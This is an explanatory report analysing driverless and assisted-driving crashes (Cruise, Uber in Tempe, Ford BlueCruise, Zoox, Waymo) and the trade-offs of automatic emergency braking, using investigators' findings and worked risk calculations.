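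Exponent says that the degraded state triggered an immediate stop, but the taxi took another three seconds to come to rest. Since its speed never exceeded 7.7 mph during the manoeuvre, its average deceleration over those three seconds was at most slightly above 1 metre per second squared. Koopman also describes the slowing as gradual. The taxi might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres), so a check intended for mechanical problems limited the harm without detecting that anyone was under the car.

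The taxi was already pulling over when Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to it, within five seconds of the impact. According to interview notes in Quinn Emanuel's report, one operator saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps". If the taxi had waited even ten seconds, an operator who had seen the impact could probably have kept it from moving. But the video reached the operators with a slight delay, and they would have needed time to understand it.

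### What the recall changed

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covers 950 driverless systems, says the software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed in place, for instance after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise updated the collision detection subsystem and said that a car with the new software would have remained stationary in the October crash.

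In the filing, Cruise described the remedy only as an update to the collision detection subsystem and did not explain how it worked. Cruise could have improved the estimate of where an impact occurred, or changed the rule so that a car stays in place after touching anything that might be a person. The second change would also protect people whose position the sensors get wrong. Cruise did not mention the map error or the failure to anticipate the first collision.

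Cruise estimated that the defect could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles by the time of the crash. If such collisions occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in five million miles is about 39 per cent at the higher rate and 5 per cent at the lower one. One crash is too little evidence to determine the rate, but it makes the lower one less plausible.

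NHTSA accepted the recall in its *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation of how Cruise vehicles behaved around pedestrians. It had analysed 2,759 reports and found five collisions with pedestrians, of which three caused injuries and none were fatal. Cruise had ceased operations by the time the investigation closed. It had installed the update in its supervised test cars, but the new response never had a long trial in driverless service.

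### Whether a car should stay where it stopped

Cruise's rule addressed a real problem, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash, as in Philadelphia. In December 2022, NHTSA (2022) opened an investigation of Cruise cars that braked too hard or became immobilised, because both made them unexpected obstacles. The agency also warned that the cars could delay emergency vehicles. Press Herald (2022) reported that 13 Cruise cars had stopped on one major road in June 2022.

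Cruise was then defending the opposite policy. A spokesman said in Transport Topics' *NHTSA to Investigate GM's Cruise Robotaxi for Braking Issues* that the car would stop safely with its hazard lights on when the technology wasn't extremely confident about moving. Koopman conjectures that criticism of stranded cars may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over so quickly after a collision.

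The problem persists. DeLatte (2026), in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*, reported that an empty robotaxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, blocked emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion. A deputy constable had to drive it away.

Sudden stops can also hurt people. NHTSA found that hard braking by cars from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users, three of which caused injuries. In one crash described in Zoox's recall filing, the software wrongly expected a collision and braked hard, and a motorcycle hit the car from behind. Zoox recalled the software in March 2025. But these cars were braking in traffic, so the cases give little reason for a car that has already hit someone to start moving again.

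The case for keeping the car still is strongest after contact with a person, because the car's body hides the area that matters most and the person may be in a position the designers never considered. NHTSA said in the Cruise recall that further movement could worsen injuries or cause another crash. Emergency crews reached the San Francisco taxi about eight minutes after the impact and asked Cruise to keep it in place while they freed the pedestrian.

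A rough comparison shows how certain the software should be before it moves. Let p be the probability that someone is under or against the car, and H the harm from moving in that case. Let q be the probability that another vehicle hits the stationary car while it waits, and L the harm from that collision. Leaving aside any risk that the move itself adds, the car should move only if

pH < qL.

Suppose the two harms are equally serious, so that the car should move only if p is smaller than q. If the chance of being hit during a short wait on a slow city street is 1 in 10,000, the car should move only if the software estimates the probability that nobody is there at above 99.99 per cent. If the chance on a dark motorway is 1 in 50, the threshold falls to 98 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but they show why one rule may not suit both roads. A longer wait also raises q, so the decision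 depends partly on how quickly a person can check the scene.

Koopman agrees that a car should normally leave the travel lanes quickly, but recommends that after a collision it wait briefly for remote assistance and move only once the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who might be underneath. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging entirely. Waiting seems the better default on city streets, but it depends on a working connection and a prompt answer, so a car also needs a rule for when no one responds. On a motorway, that rule might allow a slow move to the shoulder if the sensors show clearly that the collision was with another vehicle.

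### Later crashes and recalls

The closest later parallel is a minor crash on 8 May 2025, when an e-scooter rider hit a stopped, empty Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the collision. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) said that a car that was stopped or moving slower than 0.5 metres per second could lose track of a person lying right next to it and drive off.

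Zoox also had a separate system that detected impacts and alerted remote staff. The filing cites this system as one reason the risk did not arise at higher speeds, but does not say whether the system reacted to the scooter. The recall covered 270 vehicles. According to heise's *Amazon subsidiary Zoox*, the company said the update improved tracking and did more to prevent the vehicle from moving when a vulnerable road user was nearby. Zoox therefore seems to have changed both perception and the rule for moving off, which gives more protection than better tracking alone. Another recall (Zoox, 2026) concerned driving near active fire scenes, not the response to an impact.

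No official investigation or recall filing appears to document the decision rules behind a fatal crash of a driverless car in as much depth as those in the Cruise case. The Tempe car had an operator, so its crash does not count here. In August 2026, a pedestrian died in Dallas after an SUV threw him into a Waymo (Ardary, 2026, *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*). CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) attributes a similar account to the police. The sequence resembles the start of the San Francisco crash, but no investigating body appears to have published what the Waymo's software detected or how it responded.

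Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA under a standing order, but these reports often describe events only briefly. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report on a cyclist who was seriously injured in Miami Beach in July 2026. A car making a U-turn hit the cyclist, and the bicycle slid into the front of a Waymo that had already stopped. Waymo reported that the automated driving system was on, but not whether it detected a collision, which response it selected or how long the vehicle stayed in place.

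## The backups that failed or were switched off

A rule that delays or prevents braking does less harm if something else can brake instead. In the Tempe car, Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have stepped in, but it was off whenever Uber's software drove, leaving only the operator as a backup. In the two Ford crashes, the driver had to react to whatever the software ignored, and a camera checked whether the driver was watching the road.

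### Volvo's emergency braking

The Volvo XC90 came with City Safety, which combines forward collision warning (FCW) and automatic emergency braking (AEB). The version in the Tempe car could detect pedestrians and cyclists as well as vehicles. City Safety worked when a person drove the car but switched off when Uber's automated driving system took over.

The radar interference and competing brake commands that had kept City Safety off could be fixed. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had moved its own radars to a different frequency and agreed with Volvo when each system would take priority. City Safety then stayed on while Uber's software drove.

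Volvo ran simulations to estimate what City Safety would have done in Tempe. Its engineers created 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, with different walking speeds and crossing angles. The warning came 2.5 seconds before the original impact, and AEB started to brake 1.4 seconds before it. Without any action by the driver, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

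The recorded speeds make this plausible. At 1.4 seconds before impact, the car was about 26 metres from Herzberg and travelling at nearly 44 mph. If it had braked steadily at 7 metres per second squared, it would have reached her position at about 8 mph, 0.9 seconds later than it did. By then she would have walked another 1.4 metres, past the car's right-hand edge, although the back of the bicycle might still have been in the car's path.

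Volvo's AEB would have started only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software registered an emergency. Starting earlier accounts for about 10 mph of the difference in impact speed. More than 20 mph comes from braking hard at once instead of waiting a second and then slowing gently.

The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but Uber's more elaborate sensors never identified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Volvo's simulated system recognised that she was on a collision course when she was 50 metres away, a distance the car covered in 2.5 seconds. The warning therefore came as soon as the system recognised the danger, so any delay in recognition would have delayed the warning. Recognition could have come about 1.1 seconds later without delaying automatic emergency braking (AEB).

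The crash was also near the limits of City Safety's abilities. According to the NTSB, its pedestrian function worked at up to 43 mph and could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph. Slowing from nearly 44 mph to below 10 mph exceeds that limit, and the NTSB does not explain the discrepancy. If the car had slowed by only 28 mph, it would have reached Herzberg's position at about 16 mph, but still about three-quarters of a second late.

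Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety centre, drove a standard 2017 XC90 on a closed course at the speed of the Tempe car, towards a motorised dummy that crossed while pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. This is stronger evidence than the simulation because the car's own sensors had to recognise the dummy. Euro NCAP had also tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology, and that car avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph.

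City Safety would probably have made the crash much less severe and might have prevented it. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it, because Uber's own software braked less hard than City Safety and did not brake hard to make a collision less severe.

### The operator in Tempe

With City Safety off, Uber relied on the operator to handle any emergency that its software could not. Operators had to watch the road with their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal. They also had to use a tablet to record unusual events.

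The car spent 31.5 minutes moving on public roads before the crash, and the operator looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of that time, or almost 11 minutes. The longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and occurred during the first lap, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes, the operator looked down 23 times. The final look began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds.

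The operator told investigators that the tablet had needed attention just before the crash, and that a personal phone was in a bag. The tablet's log shows no interaction at that time, and video shows the operator placing a phone in the console before the drive. Streaming service records show the operator's account playing a television programme throughout the trip.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had Herzberg in view 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car reached the straight section of road and she entered the left through lane. Radar had first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the car was then at the end of a curve, where drivers do not usually look beyond their own lane.

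Darkness does not fully excuse the failure to see Herzberg sooner. She becomes visible in the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found it considerably brighter than the video suggests. In a police test, an officer driving at 5 mph could see a colleague in dark clothing from 637 feet (194 metres). That distance is probably an upper limit, because the officer was driving slowly and looking for a pedestrian.

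The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight section could have stopped in time. This limit seems too strict, because the investigators appear to have subtracted their estimated stopping time of 2.1 seconds from the time left before the impact. A car that brakes steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover in the same time at its original speed.

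Police measured braking of 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, the car needed about 21 metres to stop from 44 mph, a distance it would have covered in 1.1 seconds without braking. Allowing 0.2 seconds for the brakes to reach full force, the driver could have started braking as late as 1.3 seconds before impact. That is 2.6 seconds after the car reached the straight section, so even a driver who took two seconds to react could have stopped.

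Even an attentive test operator might have reacted later than an ordinary driver. A driver brakes on seeing a pedestrian crossing the road, but Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, so they first had to judge whether the software would respond. The software would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact to stop within its own limits. An operator who waited until then to see whether it braked would have had 0.9 seconds to notice that it had not and press the pedal.

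### Why people monitor automation badly

The NTSB described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which means paying too little attention to an automated system because it rarely fails. The operator had completed the Tempe route 73 times with the software driving. Research cited by the NTSB shows that people are worse at detecting failures that are rare, so improving the software can make the person supervising it less effective.

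The same problem occurs outside road traffic. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, cited a 2001 study in which air traffic controllers were worse at detecting conflicts between aircraft when they only monitored the traffic than when they controlled it (Homendy, in *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*). She also described a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that drivers learn the sequence of a car's attention warnings and do other things in the gaps between them.

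Carmakers still rely on the driver as a backup. After the 2016 Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict partial automation to the conditions they designed it for. Five manufacturers described steps toward doing so. Tesla replied that such limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where its use is acceptable (Sumwalt (2019), in *Highly Automated Vehicles*). This makes the driver responsible for judging both when the system is suitable and when it is failing.

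### One silent second

Uber's one-second hold was too short for a distracted operator to take over, especially without an alert. About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the software sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later, three times the length of the hold. The operator might have reacted faster in an emergency.

The times recorded during the crash lead to a similar conclusion. The operator braked about 1.7 seconds after looking up. The car could stop in time only if braking began at least 1.3 seconds before impact, so the operator would have had to look up about 3 seconds before impact. At that time, the software was still switching Herzberg's label between "vehicle" and "other" and had not predicted a collision. An alert at the start of the hold would have come almost two seconds too late.

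Volvo's warning would have come 2.5 seconds before impact, which was too late for a full stop by the same measure but could still have reduced the impact speed. If the operator had looked up at once and braked 1.7 seconds later, the car would have hit Herzberg at a little over 20 mph, even without automatic emergency braking.

An earlier alert would have needed a different trigger, such as an unstable label. The system's label for Herzberg was already clearly unstable about 3.8 seconds before impact, and an alert then could have given the operator enough time. But labels may change often in ordinary traffic, and operators who heard the alert several times an hour would probably learn to ignore it.

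In a fatal crash in China in March 2025, the driver may have taken over too late. A Xiaomi SU7 using its driver assistance function crashed on a motorway in Anhui province, killing three people. OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025) reports that the car crashed seconds after the driver took control.

Much of the public account comes from Xiaomi. According to Fortune (2025), the company said the car had issued alerts because the driver apparently was not holding the steering wheel. Shen's *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three* reports that local authorities set up an investigation team, but official findings do not appear to be public. Without them, it is unclear whether the driver had enough warning to avoid the crash.

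### Ford's five-second timer

Unlike the Tempe car, Ford's BlueCruise had a camera on the steering column that tracked the driver's gaze and head position in real time. If the driver looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, the car gave an alert. If the driver still did not look up, the alerts became more urgent, and eventually the car braked to about 6 mph or to a complete stop.

The timer reset whenever the camera detected the driver looking ahead, even for 0.2 seconds. The table shows how this worked in the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash. The timer values are calculated from the glances that the NTSB lists, assuming that the first glance began when the recording did.

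| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked | Timer at the end of the glance | Total time looking away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Centre screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0 | 1.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Centre screen | 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0 | 3.0 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Centre screen | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0 | 4.0 s |

The driver looked at the road for a total of one second during these five seconds. Another part of the NTSB's report gives a maximum of 0.4 seconds, but that matches the longest single glance. The monitoring system rated the driver as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Its only image, taken two seconds before impact, appears to show the driver's left eye closed and right eye partly open.

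A driver could repeatedly look at a screen for 4.8 seconds and then at the road for 0.2 seconds, looking away 96 per cent of the time, without triggering an alert. At the San Antonio car's speed, a car would travel 160 metres during each look at the screen.

Like Uber's reclassification reset, the timer discarded evidence collected over time after one brief new reading. In Tempe, the reading was a new label, often a wrong one, and the software lost the earlier positions that showed Herzberg walking towards the car's lane. In San Antonio, the reading was probably correct, since the driver did look ahead, but 0.2 seconds is too short to find and understand a hazard. More accurate perception could have helped Uber's system, but Ford needed a different rule for how its software treated a glance.

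Euro NCAP's stricter standard for its top safety ratings requires a car to alert a driver who looks away for three seconds, or whose shorter looks away add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. The count resets only when the driver looks ahead for at least two seconds. If that clears the count completely, a driver could still look away for 59 per cent of the time without an alert by alternating 2.9 seconds away with 2 seconds on the road.

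It is uncertain whether the European rule would have produced another alert before the San Antonio crash. The driver had received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each after looking away for at least five seconds. The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That estimate seems to include the whole glance that triggered the first alert, although most of it came more than 30 seconds before the crash. The known glances within the 30 seconds add up to about 10 to 13 seconds.

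That is enough to reach the European limit, but only if the driver did not look ahead for two seconds at any point in between. The monitoring data do not cover the three seconds between the last alert and the start of the recording. If the driver watched the road for two of those seconds, the count would have reset to zero, and the four seconds of later glances would not have triggered an alert.

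Another design could use a counter that rises while the driver looks away and falls at the same rate while the driver looks ahead. Suppose the counter stood at five seconds when the last alert sounded and triggered another when it climbed back to five. If the driver then watched the road for three seconds, the new alert would have come only 0.4 seconds before impact. If the driver watched the road for two seconds and the screen for one, it would have come 4 seconds before impact, early enough to brake.

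An alert might not have changed the driver's behaviour, since the driver was looking at the screen again within three seconds of the previous one. But the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds, so even one longer look at the road might have been enough.

### A phone in front of the windscreen

In Philadelphia, the camera system recorded that the driver was looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before the crash. An image from two seconds before impact shows the driver facing forward with both eyes open, holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB concluded that the driver was probably using a phone.

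Investigators tested this in a parked Mach-E by asking a person seated in the same position to look at a phone held at the top of the wheel. The system classified the person as looking at the windscreen whether the phone was upright or sideways. The camera sat too low to see the phone, and the direction of the eyes alone did not show how far away the person was looking.

The system treated the direction of the driver's gaze as a sign of attention. The two usually match, but not when a phone is in the line of sight, so a better timer would not have solved this problem. The driver was also impaired by alcohol, which the camera system was not designed to detect, and might not have reacted in time even while watching the road.

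The NTSB still considered Ford's camera an improvement on systems that only measure whether the driver is turning the wheel. It recommended that Ford's system detect repeated short glances, distinguish looking at the road from looking at objects in front of it, and time its alerts so that drivers look away as briefly as possible.

### How Uber supervised its operators

Uber originally put two people in each test car, one behind the wheel and one recording events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to one person. It said that a new tablet had made recording events simpler and that the change let it run more cars.

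The second person offered some protection, even though they were not a full-time lookout. If two people each independently look away 34 per cent of the time, both are looking away only about 12 per cent of the time. A colleague in the next seat would also have made it much harder to watch television.

Uber could also have discovered the problem through the camera facing the operator in each car, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these reviews identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of the operator in the Tempe crash. That operator had a clean disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

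Uber's written rules were stricter than its practice. NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes posters near the drivers' lounge that prohibited phone use in the driver's seat, and a disciplinary policy that called for dismissing anyone who physically used a phone while operating a test car. Yet Uber dismissed only nine of the 18 operators and gave the others more training. The self-driving division had a technical system safety team, but no separate operational safety division and no formal safety plan.

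After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and limited each person to four hours a shift in the driver's seat. It also installed cameras that chimed and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. These changes made a long lapse in attention less likely to go unnoticed, though they did not make people better at monitoring.

### Operator, organisation or design

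The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as factors.

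There are good reasons to put the operator first among the causes. Uber employed operators because it expected the software to fail. This operator was trained, knew the phone policy and had an unobstructed view of Herzberg for several seconds. The corrected braking calculation strengthens the case, because it gives an attentive driver more time than the NTSB allowed. The operator also streamed a programme for the whole trip, which is more than a brief lapse that could happen to anyone.

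Those who mainly blame the organisation can point out that the lapse was predictable. Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, agreed with the report but added a statement calling the crash "predictable and avoidable". He saw complacency in both the operator and the company, which had removed the second person because testing was going well and had nobody watching the camera footage.

Even if each operator rarely missed a hazard, a crash somewhere in Uber's fleet could still be likely. If, for example, operators missed 1 in 100 of the hazards that the software also missed, the chance of at least one collision in 100 such hazards would be about 63 per cent. Uber had 254 operators in Tempe alone, so it could expect some of them to be inattentive when they needed to intervene.

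A third view, in line with Peter Ladkin's criticism of the lost tracking history, is that the software design was the main problem. The situation was not unusual. Landsberg noted in his statement that nearly three-quarters of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and more than 70 per cent between junctions. Uber had trained its operators to expect people crossing outside crosswalks, so it knew about the hazard but had not ensured that the software could handle it.

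Nobody stopped the car that night because the operator was not paying attention, but Uber's decisions had left so much depending on one person. Uber had switched off City Safety, removed the second operator and restricted its own emergency braking, and any one of these protections might have changed the outcome. The organisation and the design therefore matter more for preventing other crashes. The NTSB's six recommendations are consistent with this. They all went to regulators, the state of Arizona, an association of state vehicle authorities or Uber, and most concerned the review of safety plans before or during testing.

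### Legal outcomes

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family less than two weeks after the crash, so their claims against the company never went to a civil trial. The county attorney in Yavapai County, Arizona, took over the criminal case from Maricopa County because of a possible conflict of interest, and in March 2019 found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable.

The operator was the only person charged with a crime. A Maricopa County grand jury brought a charge of negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023, the operator pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation. Because the case ended in a plea, no jury weighed the operator's distraction against Uber's decisions about the car and its supervision.

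## Why engineers hold back the brakes

Engineers restrict automatic braking mainly because most emergencies a car's software detects are false alarms. Uber cited them as the reason for its one-second hold, and Ford cited them as a reason for its speed threshold. The concern is well founded, but it justifies some restrictions much better than others.

### Most triggers are false

Real emergencies are rare, so even very accurate software produces more false alarms than true ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car meets one real emergency every 100,000 km and that its software detects a nonexistent one every 1,000 km. Over 100,000 km the software triggers 101 times, only once for a real emergency.

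If a car's software makes one needless emergency stop every 1,000 km, it is wrong only once in 720,000 judgements, because the car takes 20 hours to cover that distance at an average of 50 km/h and the software updates ten times a second. Someone who drives 15,000 km a year would still get 15 needless emergency stops a year, and would meet a real emergency about once in seven years.

A one-second check that removed 99 per cent of the false triggers and none of the real ones would leave about one false trigger for each real one. The driver would then get a needless stop about once in seven years. But at 43 mph the car would travel about 19 metres during the check.

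Engineers have other reasons to make the software check before it brakes. A needless emergency stop endangers the people behind the car, who never chose to use the system. Drivers who experience several may switch off automatic emergency braking (AEB) and lose its protection. Engineers can also expect a person supervising the car to brake for a real hazard while the software is still checking, although nobody did so in Tempe or in the two Ford crashes.

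### When to brake on weak evidence

The share of false triggers does not settle what the car should do, because the two possible mistakes differ in cost. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, M the harm that braking now would prevent if it is, and F the expected harm from braking for nothing. The car should brake when

pM > (1 − p)F, which is the same as p > F/(M + F).

In another invented example, an ordinary rear-end crash counts as 1 unit of harm and hitting a pedestrian at full speed counts as 50. If one needless emergency stop in 100 leads to a rear-end crash, F is 0.01 and the threshold is about 1 in 5,000. The unchecked triggers above were real 1 time in 101, well above that threshold, so the car should brake at once. Waiting would be right only if at least half of needless stops caused a crash.

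If only crashes count, the fact that few triggers are real emergencies is a weak reason to delay braking. A better reason is that drivers may switch the system off if it often brakes needlessly. This applies to Ford, whose customers had that option, but hardly to the Uber car in Tempe, which carried no passengers and had an operator whose job was to put up with the software's mistakes.

The threshold also depends on the traffic behind the car. If the road behind is empty and only one needless stop in 10,000 ends in a crash, the threshold in the example falls from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500,000. With a lorry close behind, it rises. A car that can detect traffic behind it could adjust the threshold, whereas a fixed rule applies the same one in both cases.

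Time to collision matters even more. While the car can still stop later, waiting costs almost nothing and may reveal that the hazard is false. A car at speed v that can brake at a deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so for a stationary hazard the last moment to brake comes v/(2a) seconds before the car would reach it. If the car waits a further τ seconds, it uses up a distance vτ and hits the hazard at a speed of

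√(2avτ),

provided that it has not already hit the hazard before it starts to brake. The table uses a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared and ignores the time the brakes take to build up.

| Speed | Last moment to brake | Time to check a hazard first detected at 60 m | Impact speed if the car brakes 0.2 s too late | Impact speed if the car brakes 1 s too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 0.8 s before impact | 4.6 s | 13 mph | 25 mph (no time to brake) |
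| 43 mph | 1.4 s before impact | 1.7 s | 16 mph | 37 mph |
| 70 mph | 2.2 s before impact | None | 21 mph | 47 mph |

Impact speed rises with the square root of the braking delay, so the first fractions of a second add the most to it. A quarter-second delay produces half the impact speed of a one-second delay.

A one-second check is therefore reasonable for a hazard that the car detects early, but very dangerous for one that it detects late. Uber's hold was always dangerous because it began only after the last moment to brake within the car's limits. The last column at 70 mph also shows why waiting and false alarms are both more dangerous at higher speeds, because the car hits harder if it waits and a following car hits harder if the alarm is false.

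### Checks that repeat the same mistake

The claim that a check removes 99 per cent of false alarms usually assumes that errors are independent. If they are, and each new sensor update exposes 90 per cent of the remaining false detections, 1 per cent survive two updates and practically none survive ten.

But some false detections have a lasting cause, such as a bridge that returns a strong radar echo or a shadow that looks like an object. If 5 per cent of false detections are of this kind and survive every update, about 6 per cent of all false detections survive two updates and 5 per cent survive ten. The last eight updates remove less than 1 per cent of the original false detections and take 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 43 mph travels 15 metres. In the earlier example, only 1 trigger in 6 would be real after ten updates.

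To remove the lasting errors, engineers need sources of evidence that fail for different reasons, because measuring the same echo again adds little. A second kind of sensor can help, as can a map that marks bridges or a view from a different angle as the car approaches.

The check can also err in the other direction, by waiting for evidence that a real hazard will never provide. A rule that requires a stable label works for an ordinary car or pedestrian whose label changes because of random noise. It fails for a person pushing a bicycle, who resembles several categories no matter how long the software waits. The label changes because the object is unusual, but the rule treats the changes as a reason to doubt that the object exists.

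A classifier might give an object a 40 per cent chance of being a vehicle, 35 per cent of being a bicycle, 20 per cent of being some other solid thing and 5 per cent of being nothing. No label reaches half, but the chance that something solid is there is 95 per cent. To decide whether to brake, the software should add up the probabilities of everything the car must not hit. A useful check is whether the object stays in a consistent place and moves in a physically possible way. Herzberg would have passed that check, which spray or exhaust would often fail.

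### What phantom braking has done

US regulators have collected many reports of unwanted braking but far fewer of resulting crashes. NHTSA (2026) closed an investigation of 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars in June, more than four years after opening it. The agency counted about 25,900 incidents, mostly from Tesla's own records, and identified no collisions or injuries. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead in the lane. Many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road, which is consistent with an error that has a lasting cause.

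The braking came from cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, and NHTSA treated it as separate from automatic emergency braking (AEB). Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. Some of Tesla's data matched the timing of the company's move away from radar in mid-2021. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said this was not a finding that no defect exists.

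The distances involved help explain the absence of crashes. If a car loses 15 mph over two seconds, the car behind gets about 7 metres closer, even if its driver does not react. At 70 mph, a driver following only one second behind has a gap of 31 metres.

False alarms from AEB itself seem to be more dangerous. In 2024, NHTSA upgraded an investigation of about 3 million Honda CR-Vs and Accords. Carrier Management (2024) reported 2,876 complaints, 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries that might be related. NHTSA said that 31 of the complaints it received directly alleged a crash. Honda suggested that some customers had misunderstood the system's limits. Many owners wrote that dealers could not reproduce the problem or said the braking was normal. In a separate investigation of about 295,000 Honda Insights and Passports, NHTSA listed 475 incidents, including three crashes, with eight people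 injured.

About 1 in 60 of the reports on the CR-V and Accord involved a crash, compared with none of the 25,900 on the Teslas. The figures are not fully comparable, because people are more likely to report a crash than a scare. It also hasn't been shown that false braking caused every alleged crash. Still, the difference suggests that how hard and how long a car brakes matters more than how often it brakes.

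Carmakers have also recalled cars for false braking, which puts following traffic at risk. In late 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars because a test version of Full Self-Driving could set off false collision warnings or emergency braking. The 2025 Zoox recall followed collisions to which hard braking had contributed.

### What emergency braking prevents

The benefits of AEB are much larger than its recorded harms. PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between NHTSA and carmakers, reported in 2025 that cars with AEB from model years 2015 to 2017 hit the vehicle ahead 46 per cent less often than cars without it. For model years 2021 to 2023, the reduction was 52 per cent. PARTS also found that AEB reduced crashes with pedestrians and cyclists by only 9 per cent. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found in 2022 that cars with pedestrian AEB had about a quarter fewer pedestrian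 crashes, but she found no benefit on unlit roads at night.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) gives an average of 1.75 million rear-end crashes a year in the United States between 2016 and 2019. The 3 million Hondas under investigation are about 1 per cent of the country's vehicles. If a group that size would cause 1 per cent of these crashes without AEB, and AEB prevents half of them, then AEB prevents more than 8,000 crashes a year. Even if false braking caused a hundred times the 47 crashes reported, the total would be 4,700 over several years.

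That comparison supports having AEB. It is less useful for deciding whether carmakers should make AEB more sensitive, because the systems studied already had suppression rules. A lower threshold would prevent more crashes but cause more false alarms, and the studies did not measure that trade-off.

### The federal standard

The US standard for AEB, FMVSS 127, limits both kinds of mistake. In track tests, a car must avoid touching a stopped, slower or braking vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph, and must also avoid pedestrian dummies. Outside the tests, AEB must brake for vehicles when the car is traveling at up to 90 mph and for pedestrians at up to 45 mph. The standard does not allow a control whose only purpose is to switch AEB off, so drivers would have to put up with any false alarms.

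The standard also includes two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel roadworks plate, which reflects radar strongly. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. The car fails if AEB adds 0.25 g or more of braking, so milder braking for a nonexistent hazard is allowed. NHTSA chose these situations as the most common but acknowledged that the tests are not comprehensive.

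A carmaker may still delay braking, because the standard requires only that the car not hit the target and does not say when the brakes must come on. But the tests leave little time for delay. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, calculated that a car has 0.35 seconds to respond in one test where a pedestrian emerges from behind an obstruction. A car with Uber's one-second hold would fail that test. The standard does not cover Ford's rule for stationary vehicles, because Ford applied it to adaptive cruise control.

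The Alliance, Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to reconsider. They argued that a car that must avoid all contact from high speed has to brake earlier, when the outcome is less certain. Toyota pointed out that no system can determine what the driver ahead intends to do. Volkswagen argued that a pedestrian may change course and avoid the collision even if the car does not brake. The petitioners expected more needless stops and more rear-end crashes, since drivers behind cannot react as fast as AEB.

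NHTSA called these harms speculative because the companies had supplied no data showing that false alarms would increase. Its own analysis assumed that the false-alarm rate would stay the same as in current cars. The agency estimated the benefits at 17 to 21 times the costs, so extra false alarms would have to cancel about 94 per cent of the benefits before the standard stopped being worthwhile. It said investigations and recalls could address any false alarms. The Alliance thought it unfair to recall cars for a side effect of meeting the standard.

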